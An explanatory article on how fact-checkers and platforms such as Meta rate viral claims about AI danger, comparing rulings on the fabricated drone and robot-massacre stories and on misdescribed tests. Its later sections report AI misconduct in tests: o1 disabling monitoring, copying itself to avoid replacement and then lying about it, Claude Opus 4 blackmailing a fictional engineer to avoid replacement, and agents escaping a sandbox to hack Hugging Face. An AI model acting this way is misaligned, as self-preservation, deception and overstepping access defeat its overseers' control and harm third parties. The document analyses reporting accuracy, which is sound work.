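# How fact-checkers and platforms should rate speculative claims about AI risk

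## What do fact-checkers and platforms do when they rate a claim?

Fact-checkers compare a public statement with the available evidence and publish a verdict on its accuracy. Some organisations give the verdict in prose, and many also choose a category from a fixed rating scale, such as True, Half True and False. These methods work best on things that have already happened, such as a vote, a budget or the taking of a photograph. They only partly fit viral stories about dangerous AI, because such stories often combine a report of an incident with a claim about what AI can do or may one day do.

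Professional fact-checkers are newsroom desks or independent organisations whose staff research claims and publish what they find. They work in 116 countries and 70 languages, according to PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026), citing Duke University's annual census. The International Fact-Checking Network certifies many of them, as does the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) in Europe. Many depend on money from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) counted nearly 160 projects in Meta's fact-checking programme, about a third of all active projects worldwide, and cited a survey in which participants got an average of about 45 percent of their revenue from Meta. This dependence matters for AI stories because Meta writes the rating categories and tells its partners which claims to prioritise.

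Platforms mostly leave others to judge whether a claim is true. Based on the verdict, they decide whether to attach a notice, called a warning label, to the post and how widely to show it.

On X and Meta, systems called Community Notes rely on users instead of professional fact-checkers. A user writes a note giving context for a post, and other users vote on it. The platform shows the note under the post if enough contributors who normally disagree with one another find it helpful.

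### One post, several claims

An invented post reads, "Last month the AI that runs the cranes at a European port locked out its operators when they tried to shut it down. AI agents can already take over computer systems without human help. Within ten years one of them will black out a whole country." In this example, no such incident happened at any port.

The sentence about the cranes is an event claim, a statement that something happened. The sentence about taking over computer systems is a capability claim, a statement about what an AI system can do now. The part about the blackout is a risk claim, a statement that AI could or will cause harm, with or without a stated probability. The whole post is a mixed claim, which combines an event claim with a capability claim, a risk claim or, as here, both.

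These claims need different evidence. The port's management can confirm or deny the lockout, and tests of current systems provide evidence about the capability claim, but nobody can look up whether a blackout will happen in the next ten years. An event claim can also imply a capability claim. For example, if "An AI broke into a hospital network during a test" is true, then that AI was able to break into the network. But showing that the break-in never happened would not show that AI systems are incapable of one.

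### From flag to label

Meta's fact-checking programme outside the United States is a useful example of the process because the company publishes its rules. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, software in many countries first flags posts that are likely to be misinformation, using signals such as users' reports and comments that express disbelief. Meta may show a flagged post lower in people's feeds before anyone has reviewed it. Disbelief is a rough signal for claims about AI, because a true report of something an AI system did for the first time may attract as much disbelief as a hoax.

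A fact-checker then selects the post, either from material that Meta surfaces or through their own monitoring. Each organisation applies its own editorial standards, according to the Greek journalism group iMEdD Lab, but Meta also guides the choice. Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* says that partners prioritise "provably false claims that are timely, trending and consequential", and Meta does not intend the programme to interfere with opinion and debate. The port post qualifies because its opening sentence reports an invented incident. The blackout prediction probably would not qualify on its own, because nobody can prove today that it is false, but it reaches the fact-checker as part of the same post.

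Next the fact-checker states the claim to check, usually in one sentence. The wording affects whether the claim can be checked. A few phone calls might settle whether "an AI locked out crane operators at a European port", but they can't settle whether "AI is slipping out of human control", even if that is a fair paraphrase of the post's point. A fact-checker who researches the port incident and then writes a headline about AI slipping out of human control has rated a claim without checking it.

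Fact-checkers research a claim through ordinary reporting. Meta mentions calling sources, consulting public data and authenticating images and video. For the port story, a fact-checker would call the port operator and the crane manufacturer, search the local press and trace any footage to its earliest upload. It is hard to show that something did not happen, and the evidence often consists of denials from people who would know and the absence of a record where one should exist.

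The fact-checker then publishes an article and, for Meta, assigns the post one of six ratings, which Meta does not alter. Under Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, a report of an event that never happened counts as False, while a mix of true and false key claims can count as Partly False. Two careful fact-checkers could therefore rate the port post differently while both following the rules.

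Once a fact-checker has rated a post, Meta adds a notice to it, warns people who are about to share it and notifies those who already have. It cuts the reach of a False post sharply and that of a Partly False post less. If the rating is Missing Context, Meta generally adds a label without reducing the post's reach, according to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*. Accounts that repeatedly post False material face 90 days of restrictions, according to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*. All their posts appear lower in the feed, and pages cannot advertise or earn money. Meta does not delete a post merely because a fact-checker found it false. It reserves deletion for narrower cases, chiefly misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with voting.

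Software also finds identical and nearly identical copies of a rated post and labels them. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) cites a figure from Meta's own reports of 49.34 million labelled items in the European Union in 2025. The labelling of copies probably explains why this figure is so large. It is a count of posts, and the number of separate verdicts must be far smaller. A post that makes a similar claim in different words generally gets no label, because a small change of wording can turn a false statement into a true one.

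For mixed claims, the notice applies to the whole post, so on every copy of the port story it covers the blackout prediction as well as the invented part. But someone who posts the prediction by itself gets no notice.

### Who does what in December 2026

Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States on 7 April 2025, and community notes began to appear in place of new fact-check labels, according to Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025). American fact-checkers still publish verdicts, but Meta no longer labels posts based on them. Mündges points out that a note does not reduce a post's reach. Meta has reported about 50,000 published notes in the first year and a half.

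The change also affects readers outside the United States. Mündges adds that Meta does not show American notes to users in other countries and discourages fact-checkers there from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country. An invented AI incident from an American publisher may therefore spread in Europe without a note or a label.

Meta may next replace professional fact-checking with Community Notes in Latin America. On 9 September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, including Mexico, Argentina and Colombia, but not in Brazil, its largest market in the region, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). During the test people can sign up as contributors, but the public sees no notes and professional fact-checking continues unchanged. *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that a full launch would mean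 publishing notes and "transitioning away from our third party fact checking program". Meta gave no date for this. In response, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations in the region asked Meta to add notes to independent checking rather than replace it, as la diaria's *LatamChequea pide a Meta que no reemplace la verificación independiente* (2026) reports.

Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, has moved towards the same view. In its advisory opinion of 26 March 2026, *Community Notes*, the Board expressed "serious doubts" about how far notes could deal with misinformation linked to harm. It cited slow publication, the small number of published notes and their dependence on reliable information from elsewhere. The Board made no recommendation on whether Meta should keep professional fact-checking, because Meta had not asked. It did ask for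 regular reports on the criteria for choosing countries, and according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June, the company is implementing that recommendation in part.

After the Latin American announcement, the Board's co-chairs went further and urged Meta, in a statement of 10 September, not to treat notes as "a direct replacement for factchecking" (Oversight Board, 2026). Part of their argument was that Meta had told the Board the two programmes serve distinct purposes, in which case the success of one is no reason to close the other. They also observed that notes often rely on fact-checks, so closing the fact-checking programme could weaken the notes. They asked for a risk analysis of each country before any launch and a proper review of US results before any expansion. They had not yet received the first report on Meta's criteria.

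Meta's professional fact-checking programme survives in Europe, and the company's September list of test countries included none there. In March the Board cited press reports that Meta had renewed its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026, at reduced funding. The Board also noted that Meta had said nothing publicly about the programme's future, so it is unclear whether the programme will continue after 2026. The EFCSN (2026), which represents organisations with a financial stake in the outcome, wants a hybrid of notes and professional checking. It argues that notes alone would not satisfy the Digital Services Act, the EU law that obliges large platforms to reduce systemic risks, but this is its own interpretation of the law.

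The fact-checking profession is shrinking. PolitiFact reports that 30 fact-checking outlets closed in 2025 and 10 opened. In Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 45.3 percent of organisations reported lower revenue for 2025, and only 22.6 percent called their finances sustainable. The US government has also put pressure on fact-checkers. In December 2025, the State Department told staff to refuse visas to people who had worked on fact-checking, according to Michigan Public's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* (2025). A federal court suspended the policy in July 2026 while it considers a legal challenge, according to the law firm Fragomen.

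### Two errors

A single verdict on the port post can mislead readers in either direction. Suppose a reader thinks it 40 percent likely that AI agents can take over computer systems unaided, and the port story raises that estimate to 60 percent. A fact-checker then establishes that the incident never happened. This removes a reason for the belief without adding one against it, so the reader's estimate should return to about 40 percent.

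One error is to fall well below that. The reader sees "False" across the post, takes it as a ruling on the whole post, and concludes that the danger is not real, though the fact-checker may have written nothing about the danger. The other error is to stay near 60 percent. A fact-checker who finds the underlying worry reasonable picks a lenient rating, or softens the verdict by adding that experts share the concern, and readers keep treating the port incident as evidence. People may then cite it as a real event in an argument about regulation.

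Both errors do lasting damage. Readers who have learned to take "false" to mean "harmless" will be slower to believe a real incident, while an invented incident that passes as evidence gives sceptics an easy way to discredit the genuine evidence cited beside it. However, a fall in belief below 40 percent after a fact-check is not by itself proof of a mistake. A reader whose starting belief rested on similar viral stories would have good reason to lower it once one of them proved false.

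Choosing one rating for the whole post is hard because reducing one error makes the other more likely. A harsher rating makes readers less likely to keep believing the invented lockout but more likely to dismiss the danger along with it, and a softer rating does the reverse. Under Meta's rules, the rating also affects how many people see the post. A "False" rating sharply reduces the audience for everything in it, including the capability claim and the prediction, which may be defensible. A "Missing Context" rating adds a notice but generally doesn't limit the spread of the invented lockout.

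## How did fact-checkers rule on AI incidents that never happened?

A real case similar to the invented port post began with a talk in London in May 2023. An American officer described a drone that had attacked its operator, then said that no such test had taken place but that the outcome was plausible. At least six fact-checkers ruled on the story using nearly identical evidence.

### The drone that attacked its operator

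Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a summit of the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aerospace, which summarised the talks on its website. In the original wording, which the programmer Willison (2023) copied on 1 June, Hamilton said that "one simulated test saw an AI-enabled drone" search for and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. According to Hamilton, training had rewarded the system for destroying missiles, so it treated the human's refusals as obstacles and attacked the operator. He said that after the trainers penalised it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

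The story illustrates a problem AI researchers had discussed for years, in which a system pursues its assigned goal by means its designers never wanted. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* compared it to philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI told to make paperclips that removes anyone who gets in its way.

Vice published its article on the evening of 1 June, and it drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to the British broadcaster Channel 4. Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines. Vice's log of changes shows that the editors put quotation marks around "Kills" at 8:37 pm to make clear that nobody had died. They added a denial from the Air Force at 12:55 am and a correction from Hamilton at 7:30 am.

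Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said that the department "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that Hamilton had meant his comments to be anecdotal, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023). In a correction that the Society added to its page, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run such a test and did not need to run one to see that the result was "a plausible outcome". He added that the example illustrated real challenges posed by AI.

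Hamilton thus withdrew the event claim and stood by the risk claim in the same statement.

### Six rulings on the drone

Tuquero (2023) wrote PolitiFact's ruling, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, and Dillard (2023) wrote *Fact Check* for Lead Stories, another American fact-checking site. The British charity Full Fact, in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), and Channel 4's FactCheck team both gave their verdicts in prose. Reuters' fact-checking desk published *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023). SeeCheck published a Bosnian ruling in English as *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023).

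| Fact-checker | What it ruled on | Verdict | What it told readers about plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, Tuquero | That a drone under AI control had killed its operator and destroyed a communication tower | False | Summary box: Hamilton called the scenario possible. Text: his "plausible" remark |
| Full Fact | That a drone trained by the Air Force attacked its operators and communications towers in a simulation | Prose: the Air Force, the original source, has denied it | His remark, and a mention of sceptical experts |
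| Lead Stories, Dillard | That an AI drone killed its operator in an Air Force simulated test | "No, that's not true" | His correction at length, including the "real-world challenges" |
| Reuters | Posts repeating the story after the correction | Missing context | His remark and the "real-world challenges" |
| Channel 4 | That an Air Force AI drone "killed" its imaginary operator | Prose: no evidence that it happened, strong evidence that it did not | His remark, as part of the retraction |
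| SeeCheck | News articles and headlines in the region | "Error" for articles without the correction, "clickbait" for headlines | His correction at length, with "possible" for "plausible" |

All six relied on Hamilton's correction and the Air Force's denial, so all their evidence against the event came from the Air Force. Full Fact obtained a statement directly from Stefanek. Tuquero and Dillard took her statement from Insider, and she did not answer PolitiFact's own enquiry. There is some room for doubt, because Hamilton first told the story in detail and in the first person plural ("We were training it in simulation"), and Full Fact could not find out who outside the military had devised the thought experiment. But Hamilton was the only source for the event, so once he withdrew his account, nothing supported it, whether or not the Air Force was being candid.

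Full Fact told readers that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, and Channel 4 said that it had no access to internal documents. Both still reached a conclusion. Their wording fits the evidence slightly better than "False" does, because it shows readers that the case against the claim rests on a retraction and a denial.

PolitiFact's final sentence has a different weakness. It assigns the rating without mentioning a simulation, although the headline and text are about one. Taken literally, the claim that a drone "killed its operator" would have been false even if the Air Force had run the simulation exactly as Hamilton first described it. A reader who remembers only that sentence can't tell whether PolitiFact found that nobody died or that nobody ran the test.

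Reuters chose the milder "Missing context" because it gave weight to what the colonel said, whereas PolitiFact rated what the drone supposedly did. Reuters described as "real" the story that an official had spoken about such a simulation, then reported that he had walked it back. That is accurate, and fair to people who had shared Vice's article before the correction. But the posts Reuters examined appeared after it. Some carried Vice's old headline, and one had the comment "Literally, Skynet", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. People who read Vice's headline would mostly conclude that the test had happened, and "Missing context" is too mild a rating for that false claim. One pair of rulings cannot establish how often fact-checkers disagree, but on Meta's scale this difference would decide whether the post lost most of its audience or generally kept it.

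The Bosnian fact-checkers avoided part of the problem by rating the journalism. Dozens of outlets in the region had repeated the story, and several presented the killing as a real event in their headlines. Some later published the denial or the correction as a new article and left the old one online unchanged. The labels "error" and "clickbait" describe what these outlets did wrong, and readers can't easily mistake either one for a judgement on whether armed drones are dangerous. But someone who wants to know whether the test happened has to read the fact-check itself.

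Readers of the full articles could tell that the rulings settled the event and left the risk open, since all six include Hamilton's remark about plausibility. None of the six puts the remark in the verdict, though PolitiFact comes close with its summary box, so a person who sees only the rating would miss it. PolitiFact's summary and the English version of the Bosnian ruling also weaken what he said by replacing "plausible" with "possible". Many things are possible in a simulation, but calling an outcome plausible means that it should be taken seriously when designing the system.

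None of the six examined whether Hamilton was right about this. Full Fact came nearest by citing a BBC report that experts in defence and AI had been "very sceptical" about the first accounts of his talk, but it did not say whether they doubted the test or the behaviour. Readers therefore had only the word of an officer who had just retracted the rest of his story. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel concluded from that July's hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that agents given a seemingly harmless task can set dangerous sub-goals of their own (Wright, 2026, *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*). That finding supports the general mechanism in Hamilton's story but is little evidence about drones.

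### The robots that killed 29 scientists

Hamilton was a named official in a position to know, but the older story that four robots killed 29 scientists in Japan has only ever had an anonymous source. Linda Moulton Howe, who writes and lectures about UFOs, told it at an expo in Los Angeles in February 2018. She said that a former Marine who did contract work for intelligence agencies had telephoned her in August 2017 and told her that four robots being developed for military use had shot 29 people in a laboratory. According to his account, workers deactivated two and dismantled a third, but the fourth connected to a satellite and downloaded instructions for rebuilding itself. In a later interview, Howe said that her source had not witnessed any of this and was passing on information he had come across.

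The story spread in December 2018 and kept changing. Some versions moved the killings to South Korea, and others changed the date. Truth or Fiction, an American site that investigates rumours, found that a satirical website had added a laboratory chief called Dexter and a girl called Dee-Dee, both characters from a children's cartoon. Many people shared the story alongside real warnings about AI. An Instagram post from August 2022 was captioned "This is what Elon was talking about" and ended with Elon Musk's voice saying that AI is "far more dangerous than nukes". The post was a mixed claim because it used an invented massacre to support Musk's warning.

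The American fact-checking site Snopes rated the story False on 19 December 2018. *No! 4 AI Robots Did Not Kill Scientists in South Korea* (Maina, 2018) reported the next day that Snopes had called the story false, and CIMPLE Explorer, a research database of fact-checks, lists the Snopes rating as "not credible". Snopes pointed out that Howe had named neither the company nor any of the dead. It described the claim as third-hand at best, and at worst made up to liven up a speech.

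Most later rulings also called the story false. Loka's *False* (2022), for Logically Facts, gave that rating because the claim was hearsay and no credible source had reported it. In *Fact Check* (2022), for Lead Stories, Malashenko answered "No, that's not true" to the question whether robots had killed 29 scientists on 28 August 2022. Malashenko identified the machines in the video as a Russian robot and an American one, neither of which had attacked anyone in a laboratory. Czopek's *Video of robot attacking people is computer-generated parody* (2023), for PolitiFact, also rated the claim False. Czopek searched news archives, cited a Japanese ministry's statement to Reuters that it knew of no basis for the story, and traced the footage to a production company that makes parodies of robot videos. Only Reuters' *No evidence that four AI robots killed 29 scientists in Japan* (2023) reported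 a lack of evidence without calling the story false.

Snopes also has a rating called "Unproven", for claims on which the evidence is "inconclusive or self-contradictory". Much of what it wrote about Howe's story would fit that rating, since nobody can inspect an unnamed laboratory. But Snopes also drew an inference from the absence of reports, and that inference justifies the harsher rating. The deaths of 29 scientists would leave families, colleagues and vacant posts, and someone would have reported them even if the government had hidden the part about robots. If, for illustration, the press would miss such a massacre one time in a hundred, the absence of reports makes the odds that it happened a hundred times lower. The press might miss a military simulation nine times out of ten, in which case the absence of reports lowers the odds by only a tenth. A ruling on the drone should therefore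 admit what the fact-checker cannot verify, but the same admission about the robots, or a rating of "Unproven", would mislead readers into thinking the massacre was an open question.

The rulings on this story do less than those on the drone to separate the event from the risk:

- Czopek opened by saying that the video warns of murderous military robots as "a real and present danger", and ended with a rating of False. The rated sentence covers only the 29 deaths, but nothing in the article tells the reader that the danger is a separate matter.
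- Malashenko reported Musk's warning and did not rule on it. The opening question, with its place, date and number of dead, does at least make clear what the "No" refers to.
- Loka stressed that Howe is known for conspiracy theories, having described her talk as one about AI as a threat to humanity. A reader could easily conclude that the threat is one of the conspiracy theories.
- Snopes likewise presented the dangers of AI as one theme of a lecture that was mostly about aliens. It did not connect the warning to anyone more credible.
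- Reuters kept strictly to the incident and did not mention any wider risk.

The Austrian site Mimikama also found no evidence, and joked that a machine uprising was still missing from "the big catastrophe bingo". Truth or Fiction was just as firm that the massacre was invented, but it did better than any of them because it also showed that serious people worried about autonomous weapons for other reasons. It explained that Musk had made his remarks before the supposed incident, not in response to it, and mentioned a real dispute from April 2018, when AI researchers from nearly 30 countries boycotted a South Korean university over its work with a defence company.

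Most fact-checkers understandably did not discuss the real risks of autonomous weapons. Howe's story has too little substance to inform anyone about military robots, and a paragraph on autonomous weapons might have made it seem more serious. The omission matters more for posts like the one with Musk's voice, where the warning is real.

### The robots that ran from the police

By 2026 people could use video generators to invent an AI incident in many versions, without needing a lecturer or parody footage. In September, clips spread on X, TikTok, Facebook and YouTube of a humanoid robot in a blue hospital gown running through a city with the police behind it. Some imitated live television news. One caption claimed that the robot "turned and ran on its own" and that nobody had staged the scene, so it made a claim about what the robot could do as well as about what had happened.

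Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026), published on 22 September, covers the whole genre in one article. A prebunk warns people about false content before they see it. The article describes what the videos have in common, gives examples from four platforms, lists typical hashtags and phrases, and explains how to recognise a fake. In one clip the letters "ARECN" are painted on the road with the R upside down, and in another a corner shop is called "Policeice". Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) on fake robot battles, published in November, has the same structure.

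This kind of warning helps with newly generated clips. A new clip of the same robot in another street is not a copy of a rated video, so it would probably escape the platforms' automatic labels, but readers who know the pattern can recognise it without waiting for a verdict. Lead Stories also limited its claim, writing that "many" of the videos it had found were made with AI, not that every such video must be.

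It was less careful about what robots can do. One of its signs of fakery is the robot's "extreme athleticism and fast reflexes", which may mean that the maker used footage of a human athlete as a model. But real robots are becoming less clumsy. Seven months earlier, Steinwehr (2026) had noted in *Fact check*, for the German broadcaster DW, that robots from the Chinese company Unitree had performed somersaults and kung fu at a New Year gala. Unlike the upside-down letter, the athleticism is evidence of fakery only if real robots can't yet move that way, and the article neither states nor checks that assumption.

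Distrust of a genre can also extend to genuine clips. In September 2026 a video circulated of a humanoid robot kicking at a man who had pushed it in a shop. Many viewers dismissed it as AI-generated, according to Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classed the event as an AI incident in its incident monitor entry *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026), but noted that the robot may have been under remote control. The entry's explanation is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of what happened. There is also no sign that Lead Stories' warning caused the disbelief, since viewers had plenty of other reasons to doubt the video. But a list of suspicious features makes it easier for people to dismiss a real malfunction.

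Steinwehr's own ruling handled the open question better. It concerned two videos of humanoid robots firing rifles, shared as proof that China was training robot soldiers. The verdict was "Fake", based on a vanishing magazine, a hand that merged with a radio, and a label on the Chinese platform where the videos had also appeared. Steinwehr also wrote that Unitree's silence about military uses "doesn't rule out the possibility that such tests could be underway", and described humanoid robots that already patrol with Chinese police. The word "Fake" helps too, because it describes a video and can hardly apply to a prediction.

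In May 2023, PolitiFact checked an animation of a robot attacking a factory worker that was circulating as real footage. O'Rourke (2023), in *Are we seeing a machine uprising?*, answered the title question with "No". The evidence showed that filmmakers had created the clip, but it could not show whether an uprising was happening, however unlikely one was.

### Was a plain "False" the right verdict?

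There is a good case for rating these posts false, because they said something had happened that had not. That claim also made them persuasive, because "a drone attacked its operator" looks like proof, whereas "a drone might attack its operator" is an argument. A softer rating would leave the apparent proof in place. A short verdict is also easy to reuse when a story comes back, as the one about the massacred scientists did for years. In February 2024, X users were still rating a note, based on the Snopes article, that explained why the massacre was probably made up, according to Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024).

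However, more people see a rating than read the article behind it. In the drone case, the one person who knew the facts had said that the test never happened but that the result was plausible, and "False" conveys only the first point. It also leaves out that an Air Force officer did tell the story, so people who shared it in good faith on 1 June may feel that the fact-checker is denying something they read themselves. And when the post includes a genuine warning, as with Musk's, the rating also covers words that nobody has checked.

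These objections are more about what the verdict covered than how harsh it was. "False" was the right rating for the claim about the 29 scientists, and a milder word would have misled readers. It was also a defensible answer to whether the Air Force ran the simulation, though "no evidence, and the source has withdrawn it" describes the grounds more exactly. PolitiFact erred by rating a sentence that left out the simulation and by keeping Hamilton's view of the risk separate from the rating. A ruling on the drone claim could correct both errors without being more lenient about the event.

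## How did fact-checkers rule on AI incidents that were real but misdescribed?

The drone attack and the massacre of 29 scientists never happened. Other viral stories misdescribe a real event, usually a laboratory test. A rating of "False" fits these stories poorly, because anyone who looks up the test will find that it took place. Fact-checkers formally rated the best-known early case, from 2017, but they mostly explained later ones in prose or did not cover them.

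### The chatbots that stopped writing proper English

In June 2017 Facebook's AI researchers described an experiment in which two chatbots bargained over a set of objects, such as two books, a hat and three balls. Each object was worth a different number of points to each bot, and neither was given the other's values, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. Both scored nothing if they had no deal after ten rounds. The researchers rewarded good deals but gave no reward for ordinary English, and the messages drifted into strings of repeated words. The strings still carried meaning, and Fortune (2026) translated one as "I'll have three, and you have everything else." The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they changed the set-up to require English.

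About six weeks later, news outlets around the world reported the story as an emergency. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) collected some of the coverage, including a British tabloid that asked "Are machines taking over?" BOOM traced how this happened. A technology site reported the switch back to English in mid-July. At the end of the month, just after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued in public about the dangers of AI, other sites reported the switch as a shutdown. Many Indian outlets copied a news agency, which had cited one website, which had linked to another.

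The viral story claimed that the bots had invented a language and that Facebook had shut them down out of fear. The people who debunked it agreed only that fear was not the reason. The Register denied that there was a language, whereas Fortune described an efficient shorthand. BOOM ruled that Facebook had "only reprogrammed" the bots. But WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) and The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* accepted the shutdown and attributed it to the bots' poor performance. A Facebook spokesperson told eWeek, in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, that researchers had made the systems stop because the invented language was affecting their study.

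The formal ratings also differ. David Emery of Snopes checked the story on 1 August 2017, and CIMPLE Explorer lists the ruling as "not credible". USA Today chose Partly False. These ratings need not conflict, because they depend heavily on how the claim is worded. Snopes tested the claim that "concerned" researchers had "hurriedly abandoned" the program once they noticed the new language. There was no evidence of the alarm and haste that make up most of that claim. The looser claim that Facebook stopped two bots that had developed their own language is at least half right.

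BOOM relied mostly on its weakest point, that Facebook had not shut the bots down. Mark Wilson, who wrote the mid-July article, agreed that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots, but told BOOM that this "probably" meant switching them off for a moment. Whether that counts as a shutdown hardly matters, because the supposed motive was what frightened people. A verdict that addressed the motive, such as "Facebook did not stop the bots out of fear", would have avoided Wilson's objection.

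### The model that denied what it had done

OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024 with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. Posts soon claimed that o1 had lied to researchers to avoid a shutdown.

The tests were the work of Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI systems. Its staff gave o1 a task and, in most of the tests, a firm instruction to pursue one goal. During the task the model found clear evidence that its developers or users wanted something else. It could then adopt their goal, openly pursue its own, or pursue its own in secret. Apollo built the scenarios so that secrecy was the best strategy, and OpenAI (2024) cautioned that they did not necessarily represent typical use. The card gives these rates:

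| What o1 did | With the firm instruction | With a goal but no firm instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to disable a monitoring system | 5% | Under 1% |
| Tried to copy itself and overwrite its replacement | 2% | 0% |
| Secretly altered data to suit its goal | 19% | 6% |
| Denied or falsely explained its actions when questioned later | 99% | 95% |

The denial rates cover only runs in which o1 had already misbehaved, so the sequence that made the story famous, a copying attempt followed by a lie, occurred in about one run in fifty of that test. The phrase "lied to avoid shutdown" also merges two steps. o1 gave the false answers in interviews after the task, and OpenAI's summary does not establish that it did so to prevent a shutdown.

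Snopes' *AI Models Were Caught Lying to Researchers in Tests* confirmed the core of the story, and its headline added, "But It's Not Time to Worry Just Yet". Snopes' newsletter told readers that the tasks "incentivize scheming" and that five of the six models tested had shown some ability to scheme. This was more informative than a one-word rating, but the headline also judged the risk, on thin evidence. Apollo thought o1 was too weak as an agent to cause a catastrophe, but OpenAI presented this as a subjective judgement and noted that Apollo had not designed its tests to measure that risk directly.

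The newsletter Transformer made the most useful correction, to one of its own articles. *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* originally gave the 5 and 2 percent figures without mentioning the instruction behind them. After readers objected, the author added the missing context on 6 December, apologised, and left the first version in place for comparison.

The author also argued that the result still mattered. Apollo had told o1 to achieve its goal at all costs, as an ordinary customer might, but had never told it to evade oversight. This is a good argument against dismissing the tests, because o1 got its goal from the instruction but found the method without help. However, the addendum also overstates the case when it concludes that an AI system with a goal to pursue "will try to avoid oversight" when oversight gets in the way, since o1 did so one time in twenty in the test.

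The story spread without the correction. In June 2025 Urbain (2025) wrote in an AFP news agency report, *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, that o1 had tried to download itself onto external servers, but did not mention how often this happened or what instruction the model had been given. In August 2025 the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es logged the claim in its public database after people sent it in. One version mentioned controlled tests, while another described developers trying to destroy a faulty application that began copying itself. A year later the database entry, *¿Un modelo de IA intentó copiarse a sí mismo en servidores externos?* (2025), was still open, with a notice that nobody had investigated it.

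### Blackmail without a victim

In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a system card for its Claude Opus 4 model that described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. Invented emails implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, according to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*. Under these conditions, the model often threatened to reveal the affair, but no real engineer was at risk.

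Some early reports made clear that the scenario was fictional. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) referred to "fictional emails" in describing the test. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, left the fiction out of the headline but put "fictional test" in the first line of the summary. Urbain's AFP report opened with Claude "blackmailing an engineer" and later explained that such behaviour appeared only in extreme stress tests, but never mentioned that the engineer was invented.

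By December 2025, the story was circulating in Spain as news. Ara's *The AI that threatened to reveal infidelity (and other stories)* (2025) named La Vanguardia, El Español and La Razón among the papers whose headlines suggested that an AI had blackmailed a real researcher. Ara's columnist replied that "this didn't actually happen", which overstates the correction, because the model did write the threats, though to a fictional person.

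No fact-checker appears to have rated the blackmail story in English or Spanish. It is hard to rate because the developer itself was the source and "an AI chose blackmail in a test" is true. Most of the misleading versions left something out without adding anything false, so a fact-checker looking for provably false statements could easily miss them.

### The break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave fact-checkers an incident at a real company rather than a fictional one. It involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Loreben Tuquero, who had rated the drone story False for PolitiFact in 2023, covered the attack for PolitiFact in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026), which PBS carried on 2 September. The article gave no rating. It confirmed that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment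 without internet access and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test. It also covered an incident in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

Tuquero then addressed, under separate headings, whether the agents were conscious and whether something similar could happen on a larger scale. On consciousness, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said that agents go rogue for various reasons, "but sentience is not one of them". The separate headings let a reader accept that the break-in happened without accepting everything people inferred from it.

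Tuquero's answer on scale is less satisfactory. Tuquero cited a journalist's scenario in which agents inside American military systems launch nuclear strikes, and reported that experts "shared his concerns about attacks on institutions". The article then moves on to hacked computers and bank accounts. Nobody quoted in it assesses the nuclear scenario, so a quick reader could think the experts endorsed it.

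Maldita.es was slow to rule even on whether the basic event had happened. On 23 July it logged the claim that an AI model had acted on its own and hacked another company, with a link to a Spanish public broadcaster's report. Maldita.es' *¿Un modelo de IA ha actuado por libre?* (2026) still carried a "not yet verified" notice in August, after both companies had confirmed the break-in. The notice accurately described the fact-checker's own work, but it did not help people who consulted the database learn that a story that sounded like a hoax was true.

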